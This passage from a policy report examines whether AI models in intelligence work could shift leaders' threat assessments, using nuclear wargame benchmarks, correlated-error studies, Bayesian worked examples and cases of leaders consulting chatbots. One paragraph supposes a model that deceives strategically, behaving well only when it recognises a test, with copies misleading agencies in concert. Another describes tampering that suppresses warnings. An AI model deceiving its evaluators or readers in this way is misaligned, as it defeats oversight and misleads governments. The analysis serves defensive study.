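*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to threat assessment because the models had to predict what their opponent would do. Payne, a scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed its opponent's credibility, forecast its next move, and then announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

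The possible actions formed a ladder of 30 steps, scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the steps but not the scores. Payne used the scores to measure how far each forecast was from the opponent's actual move.

| Model | Average error, in points | Overall lean | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
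|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | Overestimated aggression by 6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | Underestimated aggression by 43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | Overestimated aggression by 55 | 51% | 8% |

These figures are the most direct evidence on whether models' judgments of a rival are biased in one direction, and the results differ by model. GPT-5.2 predicted too much restraint, Gemini predicted too much aggression, and Claude's errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

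The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because the steps on the ladder are unevenly spaced. Artillery exchanges at the border score 60 and all-out conventional war scores 100. A model that predicted artillery exchanges when the opponent chose all-out war would be only 40 points off, so its forecast would count as a good one. For a government deciding whether to mobilize, that mistake would be disastrous. Payne's accuracy table also doesn't include a simple forecast for comparison, such as assuming that the opponent will repeat its last move.

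The worst misreadings came in games with a deadline. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy major cities and won. Claude had described GPT-5.2's past behavior reasonably well, but GPT-5.2 now had a reason to act differently because restraint meant certain defeat. Human analysts can make the same mistake about a foreign leader who has backed down several times but would lose power by doing so again.

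GPT-5.2 made a different mistake about Claude, which often took more aggressive actions than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude could not control its own escalation. Payne argues that Claude was following a deliberate strategy and that GPT-5.2 had projected its own preference for consistency onto Claude.

### Why nuclear weapons appeared in 95 percent of the games

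At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76 percent. Strategic nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had picked a lower step, and a random accident built into the game raised it to the top. No model chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession or withdrawal, even when losing.

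The game's rules explain part of this. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game. Threats to destroy cities earned less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, while hesitation meant annihilation. In another, they were told that there was a taboo against nuclear weapons but that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national destruction. The 95 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often these models would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

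But the rules cannot fully explain the models' behavior, since it differed between models under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a game without a deadline, neither side did more than hint at nuclear use over 40 turns. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games and never chose strategic nuclear war.

Payne had no human comparison group, and human players might also have escalated under these rules. He cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and did not respond meaningfully to differences between opponents. The second weakness matters more for threat assessment, which depends on telling adversaries apart.

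### Advice that depends on the country

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has tested models on foreign-policy choices involving real countries. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) reports that models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B escalated significantly more than the other models.

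CSIS and the company Scale AI followed this with a larger test on nuclear policy. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight newer models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the stakes. Each model answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

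In the escalation scenarios, the models almost never chose to use nuclear weapons, but they often threatened to. Threats and use together made up 8 percent of ERNIE's answers, the lowest share, and 23 percent of GLM's, the highest. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's country was a poor guide to a model's behavior. A model's record on escalation was also a poor guide to its advice on other subjects. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the seven other models.

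In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in an average of 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 percent when advising Pakistan and 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

The United States was among the countries that received more forceful advice in the 2025 benchmark, but it received the fewest nuclear recommendations in 2026. The two results may be compatible, because the second counts only nuclear options and comes from different models. Still, an agency should not assume that a bias measured in one model on one kind of question will appear in other models or on other kinds of questions.

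These differences may also reflect real policy. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and some of the models' answers mentioned that pledge. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call the differences a bias. They had neither correct answers nor answers from human experts to compare with the models' choices.

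The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same question matched in only 43 percent of the escalation cases. In 24 percent, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. This happened in 42 percent of cases for DeepSeek and 13 percent for Gemini. Two analysts could ask the same model the same question and get opposite advice. Consistency does not prove good judgement, however, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

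Both benchmarks varied the country asking for advice, but to test threat assessment, researchers would need to vary the adversary. They could give a model the clerk's note several times, changing only the name of the country whose sixty vehicles had reached the border, and ask how likely an attack was. A study cited by Jensen and colleagues gives some reason to expect different answers. In that study, which was based on United Nations Security Council records, models generally favored Western countries and disfavored Russia. But an analyst would have to decide how much of any difference was justified, because some governments are more likely to attack than others.

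### From playing a game to giving a probability

A threat assessment should give accurate probabilities, whereas a player tries to win, sometimes by bluffing or assuming the worst. Forecasters are well calibrated when the events they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. In Payne's games, the model with the smallest forecasting errors won most often and the one with the largest errors won least often, but with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one, mainly because it was more willing to escalate under a deadline.

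Researchers can score probability forecasts against real events with the Brier score. For each question, they subtract the forecast from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference. They then average the squares over all the questions. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Estimate in the 98 quiet months | Estimate in the two months with attacks | Brier score |
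|---|---|---|---|
| Always alarmed | 20% | 20% | 0.052 |
| Always calm | 2% | 2% | 0.020 |
| Notices a difference | 5% | 40% | 0.010 |

The calm forecaster is perfectly calibrated and scores far better than the alarmed one, but it gives no warning of either attack. The third forecaster is the most useful, though its score is only a hundredth of a point better than the calm one's, and that difference depends on two events. Readers might still miss its warnings, because 40 percent counts as "unlikely" under the analytic standards.

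Language models could plausibly do this work well. A model can answer thousands of date-specific questions about elections, ceasefires and troop movements, far more than any analyst could, so researchers could measure its bias and correct for it. The simulations and the nuclear benchmark can't test whether models do this work well because they contain no real events to score answers against. A proper test would give a model and analysts the same information and the same questions, using only questions whose answers became known after the model's training.

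Good results would justify some trust in a model's forecasts of public events, but less when the outcome depends on a secret decision by a few people. A model could forecast elections well by reading polls, but it would have no comparable source for predicting an order to attack. An agency could use its own classified questions to test how well a model forecasts such decisions, provided it recorded the model's probabilities before the outcome was known and kept the forecasts that turned out wrong.

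## How much access and reliance it would take to change a leadership's view

A model has no influence if nobody uses it, however well calibrated it is. A poor model could help start a war if its output reaches decision-makers unchecked. The scales below, devised for this report, compare the cases by access and reliance. Their steps are not equal in size.

| Access | What the AI does | What it could shift |
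|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads open sources | Which public reports the analyst reads |
| 2 | Reads classified reports from all sources | Which secret reports the analyst reads, and which seem to support each other |
| 3 | Drafts assessments | The framing of a finding and the stated probability |
| 4 | Issues warnings or products without an analyst | The probability that reaches the leader's staff, and when |
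| 5 | Briefs leaders or directs collection | The leader's belief, or the evidence available next month |

In the railway clerk's case, an AI on the first step never receives his note, while one on the fourth can send the leader's staff a warning of an attack before any analyst has read it.

Directing collection belongs at the top because it can influence a leader as much as a briefing does. If a system that predicts an attack keeps directing satellites to look for tanks and requests no information on freight bookings, a month later the agency will have many more pictures of tanks and nothing new on freight. Moscow got a similar result in the 1980s by ordering its officers to look for preparations for war. Grunspan and colleagues want to use AI to run collection, analysis and distribution at the same time, with each adapting to the others. This is still a proposal for intelligence analysis,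 but The Cipher Brief reports that US Cyber Command and the NSA increasingly work this way in cyber operations.

| Reliance | How people treat the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | They check every claim against the original reports |
| 2 | They check the claims that matter most |
| 3 | They accept the output unless something looks wrong |
| 4 | They act on it without checking, although independent evidence exists |
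| 5 | They have no independent channel left |

A government can lose its last independent channel of information without anyone deciding to give it up. If the translators, the analysts and a rival agency all come to use one model, even a careful reader who asks for a second opinion will get the same opinion from the same model.

An AI with high access does little harm if people check everything it produces. An AI that briefs a president whose staff verify each claim may be less dangerous than one that only sorts reports but sets some aside that nobody opens.

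### Where the cases fall

The clearest public example of machine-generated intelligence being issued without an analyst comes from the NGA, the agency for satellite intelligence. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Whitworth, described products that were "100 percent machine-generated", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Each is labeled "machine-generated GEOINT", and a chart shows whether software analyzed the image, distributed the product or did both. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know when a product was machine-generated so that they could ask more questions. He also thought a person might need to double-check the model in matters such as targeting and warning. The NGA would not release the label's full text, and Whitworth gave no example of a decision based on these products.

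The table includes two cases about people, Curveball and the 2025 assessment of Iran, and gives them the nearest equivalent score. Donald Trump and Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, appear because both have asked chatbots questions themselves.

| Case | Access | Reliance | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computer model, 1980s | 4 | Unknown | Whether the Politburo acted on the score |
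| Curveball, 2002 (a person) | 3, through analysts | 4 | How far he changed leaders' minds |
| Assessment of Iran, 2025 (by people) | 5 | None, as the president rejected it | What persuaded him instead |
| GenAI.mil | 1, but it also drafts | Varies by user | How many answers users check |
| The NGA's machine-generated products | 4 | Unknown | Who acted on them |
| The CIA's AI-written report | 3 or 4 | Unknown | Who checked it and who read it |
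| Assistants planned for CIA analysts | 2 and 3 | None yet | Whether the analyst or the assistant will draft first |
| Language models in Maven | 2 and 3 | Probably 3 | What their summaries left out |
| False report about the Chinese ship | 3 | 4, until officials traced it | Which chatbot the analyst used |
| Trump's questions to Grok | 5 | Unknown | Whether the answers affected a decision |
| Kristersson's "second opinion" | 5 | Unknown | Whether he asks about foreign threats |

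Reliance is unknown in most of the cases where access is highest. Governments announce what a system can do but rarely publish how its users checked the results. The Chinese ship is an exception because anonymous officials described both. Military commanders believed the report about the ship, but there is no public evidence that it reached the president.

### One finding counted three times

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the clerk's army is preparing an attack. An AI-based report then concludes that it is. In past cases the model reached that conclusion 80 percent of the time when an attack was coming and 20 percent of the time when it was not, so the report is four times likelier if the attack is real. The leader can work out the new probability in three steps:

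1. Convert 5 percent into odds. Five chances for and 95 against is 1 to 19.
2. Multiply the odds by four, which gives 4 to 19.
3. Convert back. Four divided by 23 is about 17 percent.

Now suppose three agencies give the same model the same documents, and each sends the leader the model's finding. They have repeated one finding, so the probability should stay at 17 percent. If the leader treats the three reports as independent confirmations, he multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 19 by four three times and gets 64 to 19, or about 77 percent.

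In the wording of the analytic standards, the estimated likelihood of the attack has gone from "very unlikely" to "likely" without any new facts. Few leaders do this arithmetic, but anyone who hears the same warning from three agencies may feel much surer than after hearing it once. This mistake could arise when somebody combines the three findings, even if each agency described its own accurately.

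Most real cases fall between complete repetition and complete independence. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a formula for how many independent forecasters a group is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. The table applies the formula to the three agencies and multiplies the odds by four for each independent report, and by less for a fraction of a report. This is a shortcut, since a correlation across many questions may not hold for a particular warning.

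| Correlation between the three reports' errors | Independent reports they are worth | What the leader should believe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (one finding, repeated) | 1 | 17% |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 21% |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 35% |
| 0 (fully independent) | 3 | 77% |

The two middle correlations come from experiments with language models.

### What separate models would change

The agencies could each buy a different company's model, but this would help only if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched one time in three. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate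 models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a second one may therefore catch fewer of the first one's remaining mistakes.

Forecasts of world events are closer to threat assessment. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If agencies asked models like these whether an attack was coming, the models might all lean towards a false alarm.

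The 0.77 probably overstates shared mistakes. Spiro subtracted the outcome, 1 or 0, from each forecast and compared the differences. By that measure, two forecasters who both give heads a 50 percent chance on every toss of a fair coin have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that if every model gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, the models will agree more often than chance predicts even if they do not influence one another. Whether models agree too much depends on the baseline a researcher chooses.

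That objection matters when judging the AI industry, but it offers a leader less reassurance. Whether an army is about to attack is a hard question, and if models tend to fail together on hard questions, their agreement is weak evidence whatever the cause. The models Spiro used are also old now, so an agency would have to measure the correlation again for the ones it uses.

Begin and colleagues had ten copies of one small model trade in a simulated betting market on questions about common misconceptions. The ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and using forty copies barely raised that number. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy working alone, a difference small enough to be chance. Part of the cause was training models to give replies people prefer, which raised the correlation between copies from 0.56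 to 0.80 in one family of models.

Mixing models from different companies lowered the correlation to about 0.40, so ten forecasters were worth 2.2 independent ones. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, made them worth about 2. Analysts could do this easily, but a model playing a skeptic still has the same training and documents. The experiment used small models and simple questions, so it is better evidence for using several models than for these exact figures.

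Having one model check another's work has a related weakness. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. If a second model also reads the clerk's word for "exercise" as "operation", it will approve the mistaken summary.

### What provenance records and a human source would change

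If each report carried a provenance record listing the model, its version and the documents it had read, the leader's staff could see that all three reports came from one model's reading of the clerk's note. They could then bring the estimate back from 77 percent to 17, so that the leader counted the finding once instead of three times. The record would not make the finding itself any more accurate.

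Such a record has to stay with the report. The Cipher Brief complained that finished documents mostly omit doubts about sources, and the record should not be lost in the same way. The NGA's label stays with the product and shows which steps a machine performed, but a reader who receives two labelled products may still be unable to tell whether both are based on the same photograph.

Secrecy is a harder obstacle, because the CIA has good reason not to tell two other agencies that its information came from a railway clerk. It could instead give each source a code that appears on every report based on that source, as "Curveball" did in some American reports. Readers who saw the same code on three reports would know that all three came from one source, without learning who he is. Every summary and draft has to keep the code, because if an AI assistant removed it as clutter, readers could again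 mistake one source for several.

A human source can add new evidence, which a second model or a better record cannot. Suppose an officer in the clerk's army, who has never heard of the clerk, reports that his unit has orders to attack. If his report is also four times as likely when an attack is coming as when one is not, the odds rise from 4:19 to 16:19, and the leader should put the chance of an attack at 46 percent. The leader should not raise the estimate that far if the officer was repeating a rumor from the same railway.

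New evidence can also correct a false alarm. The flatcars' return booking might be four times as likely if no attack is coming. Learning of it would lower a leader's estimate of the chance of war from 17 percent to 5 if he had counted the AI's finding once, but from 77 percent to 46 if he had counted it three times. In the second case, he would still think war almost as likely as not, despite having seen the same facts. A mistake in counting can therefore persist after good evidence arrives, unless somebody corrects the count.

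### Error, slant, tampering and deception

The calculation depends on the model's past record, and four kinds of fault affect that record differently.

Ordinary error is the easiest to handle because the calculation already accounts for it. The model in the example raises a false alarm in 20 percent of quiet cases, which is why its warning raises the probability only to 17 percent. As long as the errors are scattered and new cases resemble old ones, the leader can trust the calculation even though some reports will be wrong.

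If a model is slanted on a particular country, its average record is misleading there. Suppose the model tends to overestimate hostile intentions in the clerk's country and raises a false alarm in 60 percent of the cases there where no attack is coming. Its warning is then only a third more likely when an attack is coming than when none is, so it should raise the probability of an attack from 5 percent to about 7 percent. A leader who uses the overall record will still raise it to 17 percent. Agencies can check for a slant by keeping a separate record for each country, although they may have few cases for each one.

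Tampering by an adversary can be most dangerous when it suppresses warnings. Normally, when this model gives no warning, the leader should lower the estimated chance of an attack from 5 percent to about 1 percent. If a hostile government has made the model equally likely to give no warning whether or not an attack is coming, the estimate should stay at 5 percent, but the leader would not know that. An agency can guard against this by comparing the model in use with a protected copy and by keeping at least one source of warning that does not pass through the system.

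Strategic deception by the model would undermine its record. If the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, the 80 and 20 percent figures may describe only its behavior on tests. Copies of it in three agencies could also mislead their readers in the same way without communicating, because they would have the same goals and see similar situations. No public case shows this happening in an intelligence agency. When an agency checks everyday summaries against the original reports, a person should make the comparison rather than another copy of the model.

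### Leaders who ask chatbots themselves

A leader who opens a chatbot gives it the highest access on the scale without any agency's approval. *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* (Min, 2025) reported in August 2025 that Prime Minister Kristersson often used ChatGPT and LeChat, a French service, "for a second opinion". For example, he asked what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Critics complained that Swedes had not elected ChatGPT. His press secretary replied that no security-sensitive information went into it and that he used it as a sounding board.

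His practice has some merit. Asking whether the opposite might be true is a form of the analysis of alternatives that American analysts must do, and the answer could help a leader ask his advisers better questions. But because he enters no secrets, the chatbot doesn't have the clerk's note and has to rely on public material, some of it written by the adversary. Its answer may also be less independent than it appears. If the analysts used the same model, the leader who put the probability at 17 percent after his briefing could treat the chatbot's agreement as new evidence and raise his estimate to 46 percent.

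South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has gone further in public. The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions* reports that he said before taking office that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis. In October 2026 he published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his view that the heads of two investigative agencies could attend cabinet meetings. According to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026), his office said he was checking legal facts, not making a government decision.

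An opposition politician, Na Kyung-won, said that Gemini had also warned of a threat to the agencies' neutrality, and accused Lee of wording his question to get a favorable answer. Lee's question was about law, but wording could also skew an answer about a foreign army. A leader who asks "What signs suggest they will attack?" may get a list of signs, while "Why might the trains have come?" allows the answer that they came for an exercise. An analyst would be expected to notice the difference. Lee's opponents could challenge him only because he had published the answer.

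The best-known American case involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes TIME magazine's account of a December 2025 meeting at which Trump spent hours questioning Grok. An official who was present said that Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. American forces seized him the following month, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

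The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked the chatbot, so its answer may only have supported a plan he liked.

The effect on his trust in Grok is a separate concern. "Many" people in a large country would celebrate the fall of almost any unpopular ruler, so the prediction was very likely to come true. Even a riskier prediction would have proved little. Suppose a good adviser is right 90 percent of the time and a useless one 50 percent. If a leader thinks an adviser is equally likely to be either, one correct answer should make him only 64 percent sure that the adviser is good. An intelligence agency would want a record of dozens of such answers, both right and wrong, before it trusted the tool with a question about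 war.

In Martin's account, leaders delegate this work to an intelligence agency. A president who asks a chatbot about a threat delegates it to a company instead. Wayne McCool advised at the SCSP conference that unrefined AI output be kept away from policymakers, but that can't help when policymakers use a chatbot themselves.

Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, thinks the solution lies mostly with the people around the leader. She argues that the more powerful a person is, the more important it is to have a network that holds that power to account. She warns that a chatbot may list sources that did not produce its answer. People can still check whether those sources support the answer, but a government has to assign staff to do so.

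Records would make that easier. On October 28, 2026, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) published a letter to Trump arguing that official questions to chatbots, and the answers, belong to the United States and that he must preserve them. The letter is partisan and relies on press reports about Grok, but its questions, summarized in MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*, would suit any government. The lawmakers asked whether the White House logs and audits these conversations, whether staff may enter classified information, and whether the companies can read the prompts or train models on them.

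A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires, according to The Korea Times. Trump told reporters that he used AI but would not explain how. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) described the letter as a preview of the scrutiny Trump would face if Democrats won the House in November. A log of the chats could also help before any investigation, because the president's briefer could see the question about Venezuela and ask the CIA's experts to answer it too.

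### Whether influence over summaries is enough

One view is that an AI needs only modest access to change what leaders believe. A model that summarizes reports could reach them through analysts, as the Iraqi informant Curveball did, and the analysts' credibility would make its claims more persuasive.

Arithmetic also supports this view. A leader who already sees a 30 percent chance of attack should raise that estimate to 63 percent after one report of the kind described above, even without any double counting. Leaders also act long before they are certain. If being caught unprepared would be eight times as bad as a needless alert, it makes sense to order the alert at any probability above 11 percent, so the single finding that raised the estimate from 5 percent to 17 would be enough. The adversary might see the alert and raise its own readiness, which the next reports could present as confirmation.

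The opposing view is that a single summary cannot get past all the obstacles in a government. Another agency with its own sources may object. If its evidence is as strong as the AI's and points the other way, the leader's estimate returns to 5 percent. A recorded dissent gives him a reason to ask questions even if he cannot judge the evidence himself. Hughes and colleagues found that national-security decision-makers want a high level of assurance about an AI system's performance and security before they act on intelligence it contributed to.

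Leaders' own convictions are an even larger obstacle. Trump rejected his agencies' judgement on Iran, and Yarhi-Milo's research suggests that leaders often prefer their own impressions. Moscow agreed to return to arms talks when the Soviet model's score was close to its danger line. In the persuasion experiments, AI changed many people's opinions, but those people had no staff and no rival source. Spiro found no sign that chatbots had changed experienced Metaculus users' forecasts, after allowing for new information. That result is weak because the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured.

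The two views partly concern different kinds of change. An AI could probably move a worried leader to take a precaution just by drafting assessments for people who accept them unless something looks wrong. Reversing a settled view would be much harder, and would probably require several agencies to depend on the same model or a leader to trust it over all his advisers. The best evidence for both conclusions comes from Iraq and Iran, where people wrote the assessments. An AI might need more access than those cases suggest if readers distrust it, or less if it reaches every agency at once.

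The access and reliance needed also depend heavily on whether the obstacles are still independent of the AI. If agencies share an assistant, rival views and recorded dissents could gradually disappear even if the agencies' formal structure stayed the same. A government can test for this by giving one team of analysts access to the original reports, without any AI output, and asking it to assess the same question as the other teams. If the team reaches a different answer, somebody should find out why before the leader sees either version. If it can't produce an assessment because nobody remembers how to find or translate the reports without the model, the agency can no longer provide analysis independent of the AI.
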